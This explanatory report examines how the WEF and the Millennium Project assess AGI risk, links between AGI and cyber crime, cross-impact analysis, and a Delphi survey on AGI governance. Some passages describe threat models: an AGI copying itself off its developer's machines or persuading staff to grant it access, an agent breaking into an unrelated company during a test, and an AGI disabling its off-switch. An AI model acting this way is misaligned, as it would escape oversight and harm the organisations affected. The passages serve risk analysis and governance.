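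Someone who thinks AGI is impossible could therefore still give AI a high score, such as a 6 or 7, if they expect today's kind of AI to put millions out of work. Another respondent might give the same score solely because of AGI. The Forum combines the two scores, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

Conversely, some of the harm AGI might do belongs under other headings. The Forum's definition of unemployment includes people displaced by automation, and its definition of misinformation includes fabricated content. If a few companies controlled the most capable AI systems, this would fit "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", which ranked 11th over ten years. A respondent who believes that AGI will take most people's jobs could record this under AI, unemployment (14th over ten years) or both.

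One survey question deals with such overlaps. The Forum showed each respondent ten of the 33 risks, chosen at random, and asked which other risks each would be likely to trigger. It reports that the risks most closely associated with AI include misinformation and cyber insecurity. The answers show how respondents connect risks, but they do not change the severity ranks. They also rest on fewer responses than the size of the survey suggests, since 934 people answered this part and only about 280 would have seen any particular risk.

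Respondents could nominate risks missing from the list, and some may have nominated AGI, but a nominated risk has no rank because nobody else has scored it. The rankings therefore depend heavily on which risks the Forum lists. In 2024, it added "critical change to Earth systems", meaning changes that could sustain themselves once they began, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Respondents ranked the new risk 2nd over ten years that same year, though they had almost certainly worried about it before it was listed. AGI's absence from the rankings likewise doesn't show that respondents think it unimportant.

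### General intelligence in the chapter on AI

The 2026 report also has a chapter called "AI at large", in which the World Economic Forum describes how AI could go wrong over the next decade. The chapter discusses general intelligence in one passage about work, without using the term "artificial general intelligence". If AI systems become more autonomous and adaptable, "achieving or approaching general intelligence", they could automate whole categories of intellectual and creative work. Societies might then have months instead of years to adapt their schools, training and welfare systems, while the gains went to the owners of capital. The passage treats general intelligence as a cause of more extreme job losses than those the chapter has already described.

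Those job losses are uncertain, and none of the outcomes the Forum describes depends on AGI. The Forum cites one estimate that the changes under way will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a much bleaker view, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In the Forum's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together and economies become permanently "K-shaped", with some people getting richer as others get poorer.

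Much of the rest of the chapter is about people's sense of purpose and war. The Forum suggests that people who lose their occupations could also lose their sense of identity, even if governments gave them an income. In its military scenario, an automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, and an adversary's AI system responds before any leader can intervene. The danger here comes from speed and error, so a fairly simple system could start such a conflict, and a more intelligent one might be less likely to make the mistake.

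The chapter comes closest to the Millennium Project's main worry when it calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". But the two organisations explain the danger differently. Glenn expects people to lose control as AI develops from narrow to general and then to superintelligent. The Forum describes a gradual shift of power that needs no sudden leap in ability. As companies and governments hand more functions to AI agents, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. The Forum adds that using AI to develop better AI could speed up progress and leave regulators further behind, and that companies doing so might stop understanding their own systems.

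If the Forum is right, waiting for AGI before acting on loss of control would be a mistake, because much of the damage could happen first. The Forum's argument is vaguer than Glenn's, because the Forum does not specify how much influence people would have to lose before the change became irreversible, or what they could observe as this happened.

Readers cannot tell from the chapter why respondents ranked AI 5th. The Forum published it in January 2026, about four months after the survey closed, and based it partly on interviews and workshops with other experts. The respondents may have been thinking of loss of control, jobs, or something else.

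### Severity ranks and extinction probabilities

Researchers who study catastrophic risk have tried to estimate probabilities instead of ranking severity. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, did so in a 2008 survey. The Global Challenges Foundation followed in 2015 with a report on twelve risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. These estimates cover much narrower events, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, than the Forum's AI category does.

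A rank such as "5th over ten years" does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe. The World Economic Forum came close to making that inference in 2024, when it suggested that AI's high long-term rank was probably due to the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. This was a guess about its respondents' reasons, since they had not answered any question about extinction. In 2026, the Forum also used "existential" to explain why environmental risks stay at the top of the ten-year list, without separating extinction from lesser disasters.

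A severity score can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because people who give the same score can hold different probabilities. For example, two people could both give AI 6 out of 7, one because they expect mass unemployment but see no chance of extinction, and the other because they see a 10% chance of extinction but expect little economic damage.

A probability can't be converted into a score either. If two people agree that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction within ten years, one could score it 7 and the other 2 because they read the Forum's question differently.

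The scale also stops at 7, so a person who gives 7 to a worldwide depression cannot rate human extinction any higher, although extinction would be far worse. Averaging the scores also treats the step from 6 to 7 as the same size as the step from 1 to 2. That may be reasonable for inflation or pollution, but for a danger that could kill everyone, the last step would have to cover almost all of the possible harm.

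Turning scores into ranks removes still more information, since a rank, unlike a probability of extinction, depends on the other risks in the list. AI would rise if respondents became less worried about biodiversity, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Extreme weather shows most clearly that the ranks are not probabilities of extinction. It ranks 1st over ten years because floods, storms and heatwaves already do great damage and respondents expect worse, but almost nobody thinks a flood or a heatwave is more likely than AI to cause human extinction.

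Surveys that ask for probabilities are also hard to interpret. If nine people put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 5.1%. Either figure can be reported accurately, but they give readers very different impressions. These estimates also rest on judgement, even when they have several decimal places, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

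To measure concern about AGI, a survey's designers would have to define AGI, then ask separately how likely it is to arrive within ten years, how likely it is to cause a particular harm if it does, and how bad that harm would be. If a respondent gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe after that, the combined chance would be 2%. Another respondent could reach the same 2% with a 10% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The first would have more reason to prepare for AGI's other effects, and the second would have more reason to prevent anyone from building it.

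## Is AGI treated as a separate risk from cyber crime?

Foresight groups generally treat AGI and cyber crime as separate risks. The Millennium Project covers cyber crime under its challenge on organised crime and AGI elsewhere, while the World Economic Forum ranks AI and cyber insecurity separately and does not rank AGI. Yet AGI could make cyber crime much worse, and weak computer security could let someone steal an AGI or let the AGI escape. Cross-impact analysis, an established foresight method, could estimate how far each risk depends on the other, but no group appears to have published one for these two risks.

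### Three possible connections

Criminals could use AGI as a tool, for example by ordering it to empty thousands of bank accounts. AGI could also attack computer systems without being told to. And a security failure could let a thief steal a company's AGI, or let the AGI copy itself onto computers outside the company's control.

In his 2025 article for The Club of Rome, Glenn writes that technological risks used to come mainly from human misuse. He says that people could misuse AGI too, but that it also poses threats "caused by AGI itself without human involvement".

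The two dangers need different responses. To fight organised crime, the Millennium Project proposes an international system that would rank criminal groups by how much money they launder, then prosecute them one at a time. A lottery would decide which country's court heard each case, and the criminals' frozen assets would pay for the system. This could work against a gang that used AGI, since its members want money and can go to prison, but it would do little about an AGI that acted on its own. For AGI, Glenn wants measures that take effect before harm occurs, such as an early-warning observatory and an international scheme to certify systems as secure.

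"Without human involvement" could mean that nobody started the attack or that nobody supervised it. In the UN crime and justice research institute's (UNICRI) *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, Lucente (2026) describes "agentic" systems that can increasingly run an entire fraud campaign, from choosing the victims to taking their money. A person starts the campaign but may do nothing after that. It makes more sense to call this crime committed with a tool, because there is still someone to prosecute.

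Investigators may struggle to find out whether anyone started an attack, because failing to identify an attacker doesn't show that there wasn't one. The World Economic Forum warns that armed forces could blame autonomous systems for their own actions, or pass responsibility to loosely associated groups, until plausible deniability became normal.

The theft or escape of an AGI gets the least attention. Among studies of the future of crime, Williams (2024) comes closest to discussing it, in *The Fifth Wave*. He suggests that criminals could strip the ethical safeguards from an AI system, blackmail or recruit AI scientists, or set up a legal AI company to attract specialists. These are ways for criminals to obtain useful AI, and he does not consider an AI that escapes on its own.

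*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques that AI developers could borrow from other safety-critical industries. One of its examples is a model that escapes by copying itself during or soon after training. The model might have access to additional hardware, or it might persuade a member of staff to provide access. The developer might then not know whether it had found every copy. The recommended precautions include isolating computers from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. Both would also hinder a thief, so good cyber security is part of keeping AGI under control. A government could easily miss this if it planned for the two risks separately.

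### An AI agent that breaks in during a test

An AI agent that enters a real organisation's systems during a test fits neither "cyber crime" nor "AGI" well. Suppose a developer gives an agent a hacking exercise on a practice network, and the agent then enters an unrelated company's computers. For the company, this is much like a crime, because it has to find out what the agent saw or changed and repair the damage. But the developer did not intend a break-in, and a court cannot convict the agent. Prosecutors would usually have to show that a person meant to gain access without permission.

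The break-in would not show that the agent was AGI either, because an agent can be very good at finding security flaws and poor at most other things. Although nobody asked for the break-in, people built the agent, set its objective and ran the test, so the harm did not happen entirely "without human involvement". Whether this was a loss of control depends on what happened next. If the developer noticed and shut the agent down, control failed only temporarily.

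Police forces deal with criminals, and a future AGI agency might deal only with systems above some threshold of general ability. In that case, neither would clearly be responsible for an agent that could do damage but had no criminal behind it and fell well short of AGI.

### What researchers on organised crime expect from AI

Williams, a professor emeritus at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote his study of what organised crime might look like in 2040 for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network. He describes four overlapping waves of organised crime: mafia groups, drug trafficking, the illicit trade that came with globalisation, and cyber crime. He expects a fifth wave to grow out of rivalry between great powers, climate change, new technologies and failing governance. AI is one of several technologies in his account. He expects people smuggling to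 be the century's major growth industry.

Williams calls AI a "force multiplier" for organised crime. He expects it to produce more complex malware, more convincing impersonations and possibly new addictive drugs with a low risk of overdose. Criminals could also smuggle goods remotely in driverless vehicles and submersibles. Small groups could do as much damage as large ones, which would make it harder for the police to set priorities. He recommends that police and intelligence agencies adopt AI early.

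Throughout, people remain in charge of the AI, and Williams does not separate AGI from other AI. If Glenn is right that humanity could face an intelligence greater than its own within five to ten years, AGI could exist well before 2040. Criminals might then be even more powerful than Williams expects, but less important than the AGI itself.

Lucente covers the first half of 2026 and is more cautious about the evidence. AI-enhanced fraud is reportedly much more profitable than older methods, but she finds no systematic, comparable evidence of how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. Police and victim data are not organised to record the use of AI, so policy depends heavily on a few striking cases. If researchers can't measure how much today's AI helps criminals, they have no baseline for estimating how much more AGI would help.

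According to her figures, an estimated 300,000 or more people work in scam centres, many of them trafficking victims forced to defraud others. If AI agents took over this work, the syndicates might need fewer captives. Trafficking could then fall while fraud rose, and a government that counted only one of them would misjudge what was happening.

### The Millennium Project's cyber crime figures

The Millennium Project writes that cyber crime grew from $3 trillion in 2015 to an estimated $8 trillion in 2023. It adds forecasts of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025 and more than $13 trillion by 2028. It names no source for these numbers, so readers cannot check the calculations. It repeated the figures for 2015 and 2023 in *New Video on Global Challenge 12* (2024), an announcement on its website.

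The figures do not fit the Project's own estimate for organised crime as a whole. The Project puts organised crime's annual takings at between 3% and 7% of world GDP, which it gives as $109.53 trillion. It uses an average of 5% to arrive at $5.8 trillion, but 5% of $109.53 trillion is about $5.5 trillion. The slip is minor, and the total would still be more than twice the world's military spending of $2.44 trillion, as the Project claims.

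A bigger problem is that the figure for cyber crime, $8 trillion, exceeds the total for all organised crime. It even exceeds the top of the Project's range, which is 7% of world GDP, or about $7.7 trillion. The Project suggests that organised crime's total income "could be closer to $10 trillion", but that would leave only $2 trillion for drugs, trafficking, extortion, corruption and everything else. The Project cites an estimate of $1.81 trillion for black-market trade alone, which covers only 91 countries and leaves out extortion and corruption. Its forecast for cyber crime in 2025 also exceeds the revised $10 trillion total for all organised crime.

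The most likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. The estimate for organised crime covers what criminals take in, while the one for cyber crime may cover what victims lose. Suppose a hospital pays a ransom of $1 million to hackers and spends another $9 million restoring its systems. The hackers' income is $1 million, but the crime has cost the hospital $10 million. If the $8 trillion is a cost, it can be larger than organised crime's income without contradiction, but it is then little guide to that income and no reason to raise the estimate to $10 trillion. Individuals or governments also commit some cyber crime, and that would not belong in a total for organised crime.

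Other estimates are far lower. Lucente cites an Interpol report that estimates worldwide fraud losses at $442 billion in 2025, and a UN estimate that online scam operations take in about $64 billion a year. The Project's forecast for cyber crime in 2025 is nearly 24 times the fraud figure. The two categories only partly overlap, since some fraud happens offline and cyber crime includes ransomware and data theft. Lucente also warns that victims fail to report many losses and that definitions vary, so the fraud figure may be much too low. Even so, such a large gap needs an explanation, which the Project does not give.

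Even if the Project's figures were correct, they would be weak evidence about AI. An increase from $3 trillion to $8 trillion in eight years is about 13% a year, and most of that period came before criminals could use ChatGPT or anything like it. The Project also writes that cyber crimes increased by 600% during the pandemic. If this refers to the number of crimes, the number rose sevenfold while the total cost rose less than threefold, so the average cost per crime must have fallen sharply. A government could reasonably conclude from these figures that cyber crime is a large and growing problem, but it could not use them to predict what AGI would add.

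### How cross-impact analysis works

Cross-impact analysis estimates how events affect one another's probability. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* explains that an organisation lists the events that matter, then asks experts how likely each one is and how likely it would be if each of the others occurred. Analysts check whether the answers are consistent and use them to generate scenarios.

Take two events with invented probabilities. Experts give AGI a probability of 0.3 by 2035 and a major cyber attack a probability of 0.4 by the same date. They also think that if AGI arrives, the probability of the attack will be 0.6. These three numbers determine a fourth, the probability of the attack if AGI does not arrive, here called *x*:

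0.4 = (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × *x*)

The first bracket comes to 0.18, which leaves 0.22 for the second. Dividing 0.22 by 0.7 gives about 0.31. An expert who still gave the attack a probability of 0.4 without AGI would contradict the other answers, because the overall probability would then be 0.46.

The same numbers give the probability of every combination:

| | Major cyber attack | No major cyber attack | Total |
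|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| No AGI by 2035 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In this example, AGI nearly doubles the probability of a major attack, from 0.31 to 0.6. Yet futures without AGI account for more than half of the total probability of an attack (0.22 out of 0.40). A government with these beliefs should prepare for a major attack whatever it thinks about AGI.

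Analysts can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing one number to see how much the others change. If the probability of AGI rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the two conditional probabilities stay the same, the probability of an attack rises from 0.4 to about 0.46. The experts' disagreement about when AGI will arrive would therefore matter less for cyber defence than one might expect.

These numbers show that the events tend to occur together, but not why. The attack could have a probability of 0.6 given AGI because criminals would use AGI, because AGI would attack on its own, or because hackers would break into a laboratory to steal it. Rapid investment in AI could also make both events more likely without either one causing the other. To distinguish these explanations, the organisation would have to ask separately about events such as "criminals use AGI in a major attack" and "someone steals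 an AGI".

The number of questions rises quickly as events are added. Two events require two conditional estimates, one in each direction, but the World Economic Forum's 33 risks would require 1,056. This is one reason a full analysis can take months. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* also notes that there seem to be no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. The computer simulations usually concentrate on the most likely scenarios and can neglect extreme ones. That is a serious drawback for AGI, since the outcomes that worry Glenn most are extreme.

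### Attempts to link the risks

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes the closest published work, a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues. They used cross-impact analysis to generate scenarios for AI and found four clusters. In the first, progress is slow and countries turn inward. In the second, power passes from governments to leading AI companies. In the third, many modest systems are spread through the economy. In the fourth, a non-Western country makes fast, centralised progress. Each cluster carries different risks, but the study is about how AI might develop, not how AGI would change the probability of cyber crime.

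Forecasters of AGI mostly use methods other than cross-impact analysis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, discusses expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. It does not list cross-impact analysis among the main methods, but it recommends a similar approach, in which forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how progress in AI would differ under another investment or diplomatic policy. The review argues that policymakers make little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability does not tell them whether their own decisions would change it. A question about cyber attacks with and without AGI would fit this recommendation well.

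The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model that uses a related technique, cross-impact balance analysis, to combine experts' judgements about causal links between global systems. The institute says researchers had not previously applied this kind of approach rigorously at a global scale. So the lack of a published analysis for AGI may reflect how new such work is, and need not mean that foresight groups consider the link unimportant.

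The World Economic Forum asks survey respondents which risks would trigger others, then maps the links. Respondents linked AI to cyber insecurity. They also saw cyber insecurity as the leading consequence of "frontier technologies", a category that includes quantum computing, followed by misinformation and then harm from AI. Many respondents therefore regard AI and cyber insecurity as distinct but connected risks, and think advances in quantum computing could worsen both.

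The map shows which links respondents chose, but not how much more likely one risk becomes if another occurs, which a cross-impact analysis would estimate. Nearly all respondents might agree that AI will worsen cyber insecurity but expect only a small effect. Crime has its own category, "crime and illicit economic activity", which only about 1% of respondents picked as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. AGI has no category, so a respondent who linked AI to cyber insecurity could have been thinking of fraudsters using chatbots, an AGI attacking on its own, or hackers stealing a model from its developer.

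## What did the Real-Time Delphi on AGI governance ask and find?

The Millennium Project has asked hundreds of people about AGI, mostly about how to govern it rather than how it would change other risks. In late 2023 it ran a Real-Time Delphi, an online version of the Delphi survey. Participants gave high scores to an off-switch and to a rule that an AGI must never present itself as a person. They were much less sure which institutions should enforce such rules. Only half of those who rated the most popular of five governance models expected it to be effective, and the other four scored only slightly lower.

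### From rounds to real time

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that at first worked mainly on defence, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. According to *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007), its researchers were struggling to apply statistical forecasting to complex problems that had no established scientific laws, so they looked for the most reliable way to use groups of experts.

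In a classic Delphi, experts separately answer the same questionnaire. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and invites the experts to answer again. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, explains that anonymity reduces social pressure and the influence of dominant people, while repetition lets experts reconsider. Suppose four experts expect a treaty to take ten years, and a fifth expects thirty because she has negotiated one. She might give way to a more senior colleague in a meeting, but in a Delphi the other four read her reason without knowing whose it is, and can lengthen their estimates without losing face.

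According to *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, the organiser stops when the experts' answers vary little enough, usually after two or three rounds. More rounds make experts more likely to drop out. The final forecast usually gives each expert equal weight.

The rounds of a conventional Delphi study can take months. Gordon and Pease proposed a version without rounds in *RT Delphi* (2006). Participants fill in an online questionnaire. According to The Millennium Project, the group's results update as each response arrives, so participants who return see their own answers beside the latest results. *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) describes one of the first uses, a Millennium Project study for a set of energy scenarios. Gordon found that the new method produced information about as rich as the slower one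 did. However, he was judging his own method, and rich information is not necessarily accurate.

Removing the rounds also means that participants no longer all revise their answers after seeing the same summary, which is a useful feature of the classic method. In a Real-Time Delphi, the first person to log in sees no other answers, while the hundredth sees the views of 99 others. If the first twenty participants are enthusiasts, later ones may adjust their scores towards an unrepresentative average. A reader commenting on Steiner's article called this an important point that methodologists have seldom discussed. People who answer early and never return have in effect filled in an ordinary questionnaire, since they never see the later answers.

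### From login to closing date

The AGI survey opened on 15 November 2023. Five days later, The Millennium Project published an open invitation on its website, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), which included the access code. Participants entered an email address and the code, answered a few questions about themselves, and then chose which main questions to answer. The Project suggested that people with experience of AI answer the more technical questions and that everyone else answer the ones on international institutions.

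Participants gave each possible requirement for AGI a score out of 10 and rated the effectiveness of each governance model from "very low" to "very high". They could explain their scores, read other people's comments and edit their own as often as they liked until 31 December. The Project promised that it would list participants in its report unless they objected, and that it would not connect their names with their answers.

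The invitation defined AGI as AI that can create new strategies for new problems at least as well as people can. It left out the self-editing and autonomy that the Project's 2024 report requires, so some participants could have been thinking of a system that does not meet the report's definition.

### The 55 experts in Phase 1

Many of the ideas participants rated came from an earlier phase, The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). A steering committee wrote 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, and how to govern and control it. The committee chose 55 "experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a doctoral student, a podcast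 host and a science fiction author.

The Project interviewed some of the 55 experts, received written replies from others and collected the views of the rest from statements online, but it does not give the size of each group. Its list of experts marks the source only for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose views come from YouTube and his company's blog. Links and notes beside the answers identify a few more sources. Elon Musk's remarks link to videos, one comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from Twitter, and the contribution from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, comes from a paper on GPT-4 that he co-wrote. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, clearly spoke to the Project, since one of his answers refers to "This interview!"

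Readers could easily miss this difference, because The Millennium Project writes in its Phase 2 report that it submitted the 22 questions to 55 leading experts and that their answers raised all the issues. Altman's "answer" on the path to AGI is OpenAI's published case for releasing models gradually. It does state his position, but he was not replying to the Project and had no chance to address the points it cared about.

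Fewer than 55 people discussed each issue. Only 15 contributed to the question about governance options, 11 to the one about rights for AGI, and 7 to the one about enforcement.

ChatGPT also appears as a respondent, although it is not among the 55. It proposed correcting behaviour that an AGI's designers had not anticipated with an audit system that would pause the AGI and determine "why and how" it had failed. In Phase 2, the Project described audit software that does this in very similar words and asked people to rate it, and 55% gave it 9 or 10. ChatGPT may not have originated the idea, since the Project could have included it in the prompt.

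### Where the experts disagreed

The respondents disagreed most about enforcement. An anonymous respondent, listed as retired from the OECD, wanted an AGI convention to have "ultimate and absolute" powers, including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if they were endangering humanity. Goertzel argued that governments should not try to control advanced AI worldwide, because it would need fewer and fewer computers and only a fascist level of surveillance could control it. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute proposed the usual regulatory tools of inspections, fines and sanctions.

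Respondents differed on the best form of governance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted to begin with something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and eventually add hardware that will not run code without a safety certificate. Lambert Hogenhout, who works on data and technology at the UN Secretariat, also saw value in an international agency but expected it to be much harder to set up than the IAEA, because nuclear energy depends on rare materials and specialised equipment, whereas people can develop AI more or less unnoticed. An anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Sciences saw no real possibility of a global model and expected different regions to adopt their own.

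They also split on whether AGIs should have rights. Goertzel would grant rights once an AGI could choose whether to enter a social contract, though he noted that AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the idea ridiculous, arguing that a machine can act as if it is suffering without having any intelligence. Russell would wait until scientists understood sentience well enough to attribute it to machines with confidence.

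Summaries of such varied views depend heavily on who writes them. The press release for Phase 1, The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), lists as a key finding that effective governance may need extraordinary powers, potentially including military ones. Of the seven people who answered the question on enforcement, only the retired OECD respondent proposed using force. The Finnish futures researchers Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) gave a very different impression in slides that share the report's title, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*. They wrote that many respondents did not want anyone to regulate AGI's development and preferred controls on who uses it and for what.

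The slides also include criticism from a discussion group at the Finland Futures Research Centre. Its members noted that the experts were overwhelmingly men and mostly from the United States or China, and asked whether people from poorer countries or the Nordic welfare states would have had different views.

### The Phase 2 panel

For the second phase, The Millennium Project wanted a wider group that included politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. It recruited participants through its Nodes, other contacts and the open invitation. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. Among those who stated their gender, 76% were men.

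The panel was more international than the group of 55 but still uneven. Europe accounted for 39% of participants, North America 22%, Latin America 19%, Asia 17% and Africa 3%. The published list of names includes twelve people in Sofia and only two in India. Recruitment through the Nodes could explain this, since an active Node can bring in many colleagues, while a large country without one supplies very few participants.

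Four members of the Project's own AGI team, including Glenn and Gordon, also appear on the list. They had helped design the study, and their scores may have been included in the results. Four people could not have changed the results much, but readers might reasonably expect a panel to exclude its organisers.

The Millennium Project gives different figures for the size of the panel. Its page for the 2026 edition of the study refers to 335 people from 65 countries, while its summary of *State of the Future 20.0* gives 299. The publisher's description of the 2025 book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions a panel from 47 countries and "300 AGI experts". Some of these figures may count people who signed in and others people who answered, or the Project may have removed duplicates. The Project's AGI governance page is the most misleading, because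 it says that 335 people "assessed" the proposals, whereas by the count in the Phase 2 report, about a third of the people who signed in answered nothing.

### Strong support for an off-switch

The Millennium Project listed 41 possible requirements for non-military AGI and published the share of participants who gave each one 9 or 10. These were the four most popular and the three least popular:

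| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch, or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Software inside every AGI allows continuous audits | 29% |
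| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% |

The panel did not always give the experts' proposals strong support. Fewer than a third of participants gave a top score to the requirement for self-reflection and compassion, which comes almost word for word from Goertzel's answer in Phase 1. One participant objected that compassion depends on culture and that policymakers should use quantifiable measures.

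Participants agreed more about what an AGI should do than about how to check that it does. An off-switch got top scores from 70% of them, compared with 33% for UN software inside every AGI and 38% for intercepting the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders. But a government could not know whether the off-switch worked without some way to inspect AGI systems.

Some respondents objected even to an off-switch, because suddenly turning off an AGI could cause damage if other systems depended on it, and an attacker could use the switch as a weapon. One suggestion was to allow parts of the system to be shut down separately. Sixty percent of respondents gave top scores to respect for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, science fiction rules about protecting and obeying people. A dissenter pointed out that Asimov himself had repeatedly written about how inadequate the laws were.

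The scores are also hard to interpret because participants used them differently. One participant liked the idea of UN software but rated it only 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave 10 to watching for early signs of superintelligence, mainly to make discussion of it more likely. The Project asked which features a system should include, but did not ask participants to rate desirability and feasibility separately.

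The Project also does not state how many people rated each requirement. It counted 2,109 answers, of which 920 were ratings of the five governance models. If it counted every rating separately, the remaining 1,189 would average no more than 29 people per requirement. If it counted each set of seven requirements as one answer, around 180 people could have rated each set. The second seems more likely, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who quotes the 70%.

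### Five models of governance

The highest-rated model was a "TransInstitution", a body in which governments, companies, universities and civil society groups would share authority. Each narrow AI system would check one requirement and report to the people in that body and in national agencies. One supporter considered this the most realistic option. Another participant liked the use of narrow AI but doubted that people could oversee millions of AGI projects, which they compared to one person directing all the world's air traffic.

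The second was a UN AGI agency that would leave some tasks to the World Trade Organization and to existing UN bodies for telecommunications and development. Critics thought these institutions were too slow and too political. Some also doubted that the UN could enforce rules on AGI, because countries had struggled to control land mines and nuclear weapons even though inspectors can see them.

In the third model, AGI would emerge from the work of many developers and have no single owner, much like the internet. This describes how AGI might arise more than how to govern it. Several participants expected it to happen regardless, so a high rating may reflect how likely participants thought the model was as much as how effective they thought it would be. One critic replied that without owners nobody would be accountable.

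The fourth proposal would put the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres, and a treaty would give all its members equal access. Sceptics warned that these centres would attract hackers and that companies would lose the profits that pay for development. The fifth was a UN agency with two divisions, one for narrow AI, including the most advanced current models, and one for AGI. Participants worried about overlap between the divisions and about who would decide when a system had become AGI.

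The results were:

| Model | Published share rating it "high" or "very high" | Votes | Share rating it "low" or "very low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 51% | 90 of 179 | 20% |
| UN agency working with other bodies | 47% | 85 of 184 | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI without an owner | 45% | 84 of 187 | 25% |
| Chips in supervised centres | 42% | 75 of 180 | 36% |
| UN agency with two divisions | 41% | 78 of 190 | 26% |

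Two of the published figures are slightly too high, apparently because the Project added percentages that it had already rounded. The first model received 50.3% of the votes and the second 46.2%, so the first has a majority by a single vote.

### How much the order means

If the 180 or so people who rated each model were a random sample of some larger group, a result near 50% would have the usual margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 180), or about 7 percentage points either way. Support for the first model in that group could then be from about 43% to 58%, a range that includes the results for the second and third models.

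Comparing two models is more complicated because many of the same people rated both. For example, 180 people might rate the first and fourth models, with 90 giving a high rating to the first and 75 to the fourth. If all 75 are also among the 90, 15 people favour only the first model and nobody favours only the fourth, which is strong evidence of a real preference. But if just 30 people rate both highly, 60 favour only the first and 45 only the fourth. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The Project published only totals, so nobody outside it can tell which case is closer to the truth.

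The order also depends on how the Project counted the ratings. If "very low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 5, the five models average 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.1 and 3.2, in the published order. Chips in supervised centres drop from fourth to last because more than a third of participants rated them poorly, and the published ranking leaves out low ratings.

These calculations account only for random variation. The panel was not a random sample, and a larger one recruited the same way could have the same bias. People who join a six-week survey on governing AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most diplomats or lawyers do, and they may be more supportive of global institutions.

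The Project also decided which models to include. In an earlier paper, Glenn had compared seven models and suggested that a decentralised TransInstitution could be the most effective, though the hardest to establish. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) includes his list. A version of the model he favoured came first in Phase 2, without a clear lead. The question about decentralised AGI named SingularityNET as an example, and an editor at a SingularityNET publication was on the team that carried out Phase 1. A different team might have offered different choices, though none of this shows that anyone manipulated the results.

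The models can be combined. A UN agency could have two divisions, work with the World Trade Organization and supervise computing centres at the same time. A participant could therefore rate all three models highly without contradiction, so the ranking does not show which model participants would choose if they could have only one.

### Questions that assumed a UN agency

Four of the six sets of requirements concern what a UN AGI agency should do or certify, but the Project never asked participants to rate whether such an agency should exist. A participant who opposed the agency could still rate an off-switch 10, reasoning that if the UN does license AGI, it should at least require one. The 70% is therefore evidence of support for off-switches, not for the agency that would require them.

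The two models built around a UN agency each convinced fewer than half of the participants who rated them. In the comments, some participants called the UN the only feasible place for global governance, while others called it untrustworthy. Yet the Project's executive summary states that most of the panel agreed on governance that is both global and national, and that most recognised unregulated AGI as an existential threat. No rating question tested either claim, although both may be fair summaries of the comments. This matters in practice because the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form its expert panel on AGI.

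The Project also didn't ask how likely AGI was, when it might arrive, or how it compared with war, climate change or cyber crime. It told participants in the invitation that some experts expected AGI within five years, and asked what governments should do about it. A person who thought AGI had a 5% chance of arriving this century could give the same scores as one who expected it in 2028, so high scores for AGI safeguards are not evidence that the panel considered AGI more urgent than other global risks.

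### Collecting ideas instead of votes

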